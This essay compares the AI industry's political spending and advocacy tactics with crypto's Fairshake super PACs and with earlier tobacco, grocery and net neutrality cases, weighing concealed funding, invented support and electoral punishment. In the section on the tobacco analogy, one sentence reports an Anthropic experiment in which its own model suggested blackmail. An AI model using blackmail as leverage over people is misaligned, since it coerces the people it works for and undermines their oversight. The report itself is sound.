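After the crypto exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, regulators brought dozens of cases against the industry. Crypto companies responded by building Fairshake, a network of super PACs. Bloomberg's *Crypto’s $135 Million Campaign Is Undefeated in 48 Races So Far* (2024) reports that the network spent about $135 million in 2024 on more than 50 candidates from both parties. Moore (2024) found that by September of that year, only the main super PACs for Trump and Kamala Harris had spent more than Fairshake and its affiliates. Cooper (2026) puts the industry's total at $245 million, probably because he also counts contributions that had not yet been spent.

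Over half of the $135 million went to four Senate races. Citation Needed's *Follow the crypto 2024* lists $40.1 million in Ohio, where the network helped the Republican Bernie Moreno defeat Sherrod Brown, a leading critic of crypto. The network spent about $10 million on each of the other three races, helping Democrats in Michigan and Arizona and helping defeat Katie Porter, a Democrat, in California's primary. Porter blamed an "onslaught of billionaires", and a spokesperson for one of the super PACs thanked her for the credit, according to Fortune (2024).

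Many of the advertisements did not mention crypto. One called a candidate a "liar" and a "bully" and falsely suggested the candidate had taken money from drug and oil companies, according to Transformer's *AI embraces crypto’s dirty politics*. An employee of Coinbase, a crypto exchange and major donor, said the campaign was about "hitting politicians where they are most sensitive—reelection".

The perfect record Bloomberg reported covers only the November elections. In a Virginia primary, the network spent nearly $4 million supporting Dan Helmer, who lost. Its influence in Ohio is uncertain. Semafor's *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?* reports that Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, said the industry "literally" put Moreno in the Senate. But Trump won Ohio by about 11 points the same day, while Moreno received 50.2% of the vote, so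 many things besides crypto money could explain his narrow victory.

The crypto industry got much of what it wanted. In 2025 Congress passed the GENIUS Act, which created federal rules for stablecoins, digital currencies tied to the dollar, and the Securities and Exchange Commission dropped several cases. Blockport's *Crypto Built Political Machine That Reshaped U.S. Elections*, an article on a trade site, credits the election spending for both. That is plausible for the law, since legislators in both parties had seen what happened to Brown and Porter. It is less plausible for the dropped cases, because the commission changed course after Trump appointed new leaders, and Fairshake had not spent money on the presidential race.

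Cooper calls these results a package of deregulation. But the GENIUS Act also imposes duties, such as holding reserves, so it is partly regulation that the industry asked for. Leading the Future says it wants something similar for AI.

### AI campaigning on the same points

The table compares the best-documented earlier case on each point with the nearest case from the AI dispute.

| | Earlier fight | AI dispute | Main difference |
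|---|---|---|---|
| False statements against internal knowledge | Tobacco companies denied dangers that their own research had found | Claims that SB 1047 would jail developers who failed to foresee misuse | Anyone could check the bill, and no document shows what the speakers knew |
| Concealed funding | The grocery association hid its members' gifts | OpenAI's child safety coalition left the company's name out of emails | OpenAI named itself in a state filing |
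| Invented support | Contractors forged letters and comments in other people's names | Acutus's apparent bot reporter; the "John Doomer" account | No one has shown that AI campaigners forged messages from real people to officials |
| Electoral punishment | Fairshake spent $10 million against Porter | Leading the Future spent $8.15 million against Bores | Rival AI groups spent more for Bores than the network spent against him |
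| Penalties | $9 million from the grocery association; about $5 million from net neutrality contractors | None so far | The main federal complaint reached an agency without a quorum |

The AI cases are much milder when it comes to false statements. The claim about prison would resemble the tobacco case only if someone found evidence that Y Combinator knew it was false, such as a memo its lawyers wrote before the firm published its letter, explaining that perjury requires a deliberate lie. Even then, the claim would probably not be fraud, because Y Combinator wasn't trying to get money from the people it misled.

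The comparison on funding is closer. Although the grocery association broke the law and OpenAI apparently did not, OpenAI hid a more important fact from its audience, even while disclosing more to the state. A Washington voter who looked up the campaign's donors could see that the food industry was paying, but not which companies. The child safety groups that received OpenAI's March emails had no sign that any AI company was involved.

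The grocery account also resembles the nonprofits in both AI camps, which can keep most of their donors anonymous. But no minutes like the association's have become public from Public First Action or Build American AI, so the camps' motives for using nonprofits are unknown.

No AI campaigner has been caught doing anything as bad as putting a dead man's name on a comment. But when Leading the Future said that a vendor had used Acutus without its knowledge, it made the same defense as the coal group and the broadband companies. All three may have been telling the truth. The earlier cases suggest asking what the client did to check the vendor's work. Five letters from one civil rights group on a temp's first day should have worried someone at Bonner. Build American AI paid about a dollar for each of its 500,000 recruited advocates, roughly twice what Broadband for America paid for fakes. The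 price doesn't prove that the advocates are fake, but it gives the group good reason to confirm that they know what they signed.

Choosing a messenger the audience will trust is an older technique. According to the Tech Oversight Project, Build American AI's vendors sought out "left-of-center" influencers, whose followers might have distrusted an advertisement from Andreessen Horowitz. The tobacco companies similarly preferred to speak through scientists who seemed independent. Their deception was far more serious, because smokers were relying on the scientists for medical facts.

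AI campaigners followed an earlier industry most deliberately when they copied crypto's use of electoral punishment, but they got worse results. In 2024 few voters had strong views about crypto, and Fairshake had no rival of similar size. Leading the Future faced both a hostile public and a well-funded opponent. It also had less money than Fairshake, which began 2026 with $193 million, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Leading the Future raised $125 million in all. Despite its spending, the AI industry still has no federal preemption law.

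The sums are small for the industries concerned. The American AI market had revenue of about $41 billion in 2025, according to Campaign Legal Center, so the $180 million that the center traced to super PACs and dark money groups equals about 0.4% of that year's revenue. Clients paid lobbying firms almost $130 million for AI-related work that year, another 0.3%, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. These percentages are rough, because some of the money came from investors and from companies such as Microsoft that mostly sell other things. Fairshake's $135 million was under 1% of the roughly $16 billion that federal campaigns cost in 2024, but it was powerful because it was concentrated on a few races and one issue.

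### How critics and defenders use the comparisons

Campaign Legal Center argues in a September 2026 study that AI donors are "closely tracking" the crypto industry's model, and that oil and drug companies set earlier precedents. It describes an "open effort" to elect friendly candidates. Its complaint is therefore mostly about the power of money, and would stand even if every advertisement were honest and every donor named. The argument gives no reason to believe that AI companies lie as tobacco companies did.

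The crypto comparison is well founded because some of the same people were involved. Chris Lehane and Josh Vlasto worked on Fairshake, a crypto super PAC, before they turned to AI, and Transformer traces Lehane's approach to his earlier time at Airbnb, where he also put pressure on politicians. But Cooper goes too far when he equates the two industries. He presents crypto's spending as the response of swindlers exposed by the collapse of FTX. AI companies have no equivalent scandal to escape, and part of the industry spent money calling for stricter rules.

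Academic critics favor the comparison with tobacco. Birhane and colleagues searched news coverage for methods that AI companies use to influence policy and identified 27 established patterns of corporate capture. The sample was 100 articles about four policy events between 2023 and 2025, according to The University Network's *Study*. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* likens the techniques to those of Big Tobacco, Big Pharma and Big Oil.

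This method is useful for cataloguing tactics but can't show how alike the industries are. Journalists write about lobbying when it seems improper, so misconduct is more common in news stories than in everyday lobbying. Several common tactics are also innocent in themselves. A doctors' association that funded research, hired lobbyists and bought advertisements to support a smoking ban would be using some of the tobacco companies' tactics. The companies were liable because they knowingly deceived smokers, and news articles rarely reveal what a company knew.

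Supporters of the industry's spending see crypto as an example to copy. Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) reported in February that Leading the Future's donors were drawing on crypto's success in 2024. Scott's remark about Moreno was praise. In their view, an industry facing hostile regulators used its right to support friendlier politicians, and voters elected them. That is a fair defense of the spending, but not of the false suggestion about a candidate's donors, which Fairshake could have left out and still won.

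Defenders of AI campaigning can also reuse an argument that lost in the earlier cases. R.J. Reynolds and the grocery association both warned that punishing their conduct would endanger political speech. That warning deserves more weight in the AI dispute, because most of the contested statements about AI bills are opinions and forecasts.

### Where the tobacco analogy breaks down

Unlike the cigarette companies, which told customers in 1954 that smoking was safe, AI developers publicize many of their products' dangers. Sam Altman of OpenAI has warned that AI could cause human extinction, and Anthropic published an experiment in which its own model suggested blackmail. It would be hard to accuse either company of hiding the possibility of disaster, and some of their opponents accuse them of exaggerating it.

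But a company that is frank about one danger may still be silent about another. Suppose a developer publishes long reports on the risk of biological weapons, while its private research finds that its chatbot makes lonely teenagers more isolated. If executives who have read that research tell parents that the product is good for teenagers' friendships, their conduct closely resembles that of the tobacco executives, because they are making a claim about their product that matters to buyers and that they know is false. People looking for an AI equivalent of the tobacco case should therefore look more closely at what companies tell customers than at what they say about bills.

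The science on AI's harms is also less settled. When tobacco companies made their later denials, researchers had already counted deaths from smoking. An AI catastrophe hasn't happened, so someone who doubts that one will may be entirely sincere. Sincere doubt is a weaker defense for harms that researchers can already measure, such as chatbots' effects on their users.

Another difference is that the AI industry is divided. The cigarette companies agreed in 1953 not to compete by suggesting that their own products were less risky than the others', and an internal Tobacco Institute document called a "united front" a matter of "prime importance". By contrast, Anthropic presents itself as the more safety-conscious developer, and it and OpenAI's president have funded rival political networks. A company has less chance of keeping a dangerous secret when its rival would gladly expose it. The tobacco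 industry eventually split too, when Liggett, its smallest major company, publicly admitted in the 1990s that smoking causes disease. Kessler later found Liggett not liable, as the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reports.

Rival AI companies that disagree about SB 53 could still share an interest in playing down a weakness that all their products have, so their division doesn't fully protect the public.

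Comparison is difficult mainly because outsiders have seen very few of the AI companies' internal documents. In the tobacco, climate, net neutrality and grocery cases, the decisive papers became public because a court or an attorney general could demand them. Disclosure took four years for net neutrality and 14 for the Global Climate Coalition's draft. The public got most of the tobacco papers more than 40 years after the Frank Statement. For AI, the public has some leaked Slack messages, a few texts to reporters and material from Elon Musk's lawsuit.

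The lack of an incriminating memo is therefore weak evidence of innocence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a company has deceived the public, and only a 10% chance that a guilty company's documents would come out within three years. If nothing appears in that time, their estimate of the probability of guilt should fall only to about 47%. The lack of a memo is not evidence of guilt either. A critic who cites the tobacco companies to suggest that an AI company must be hiding something has added no evidence, and still needs to show that an executive knew a particular statement was false.
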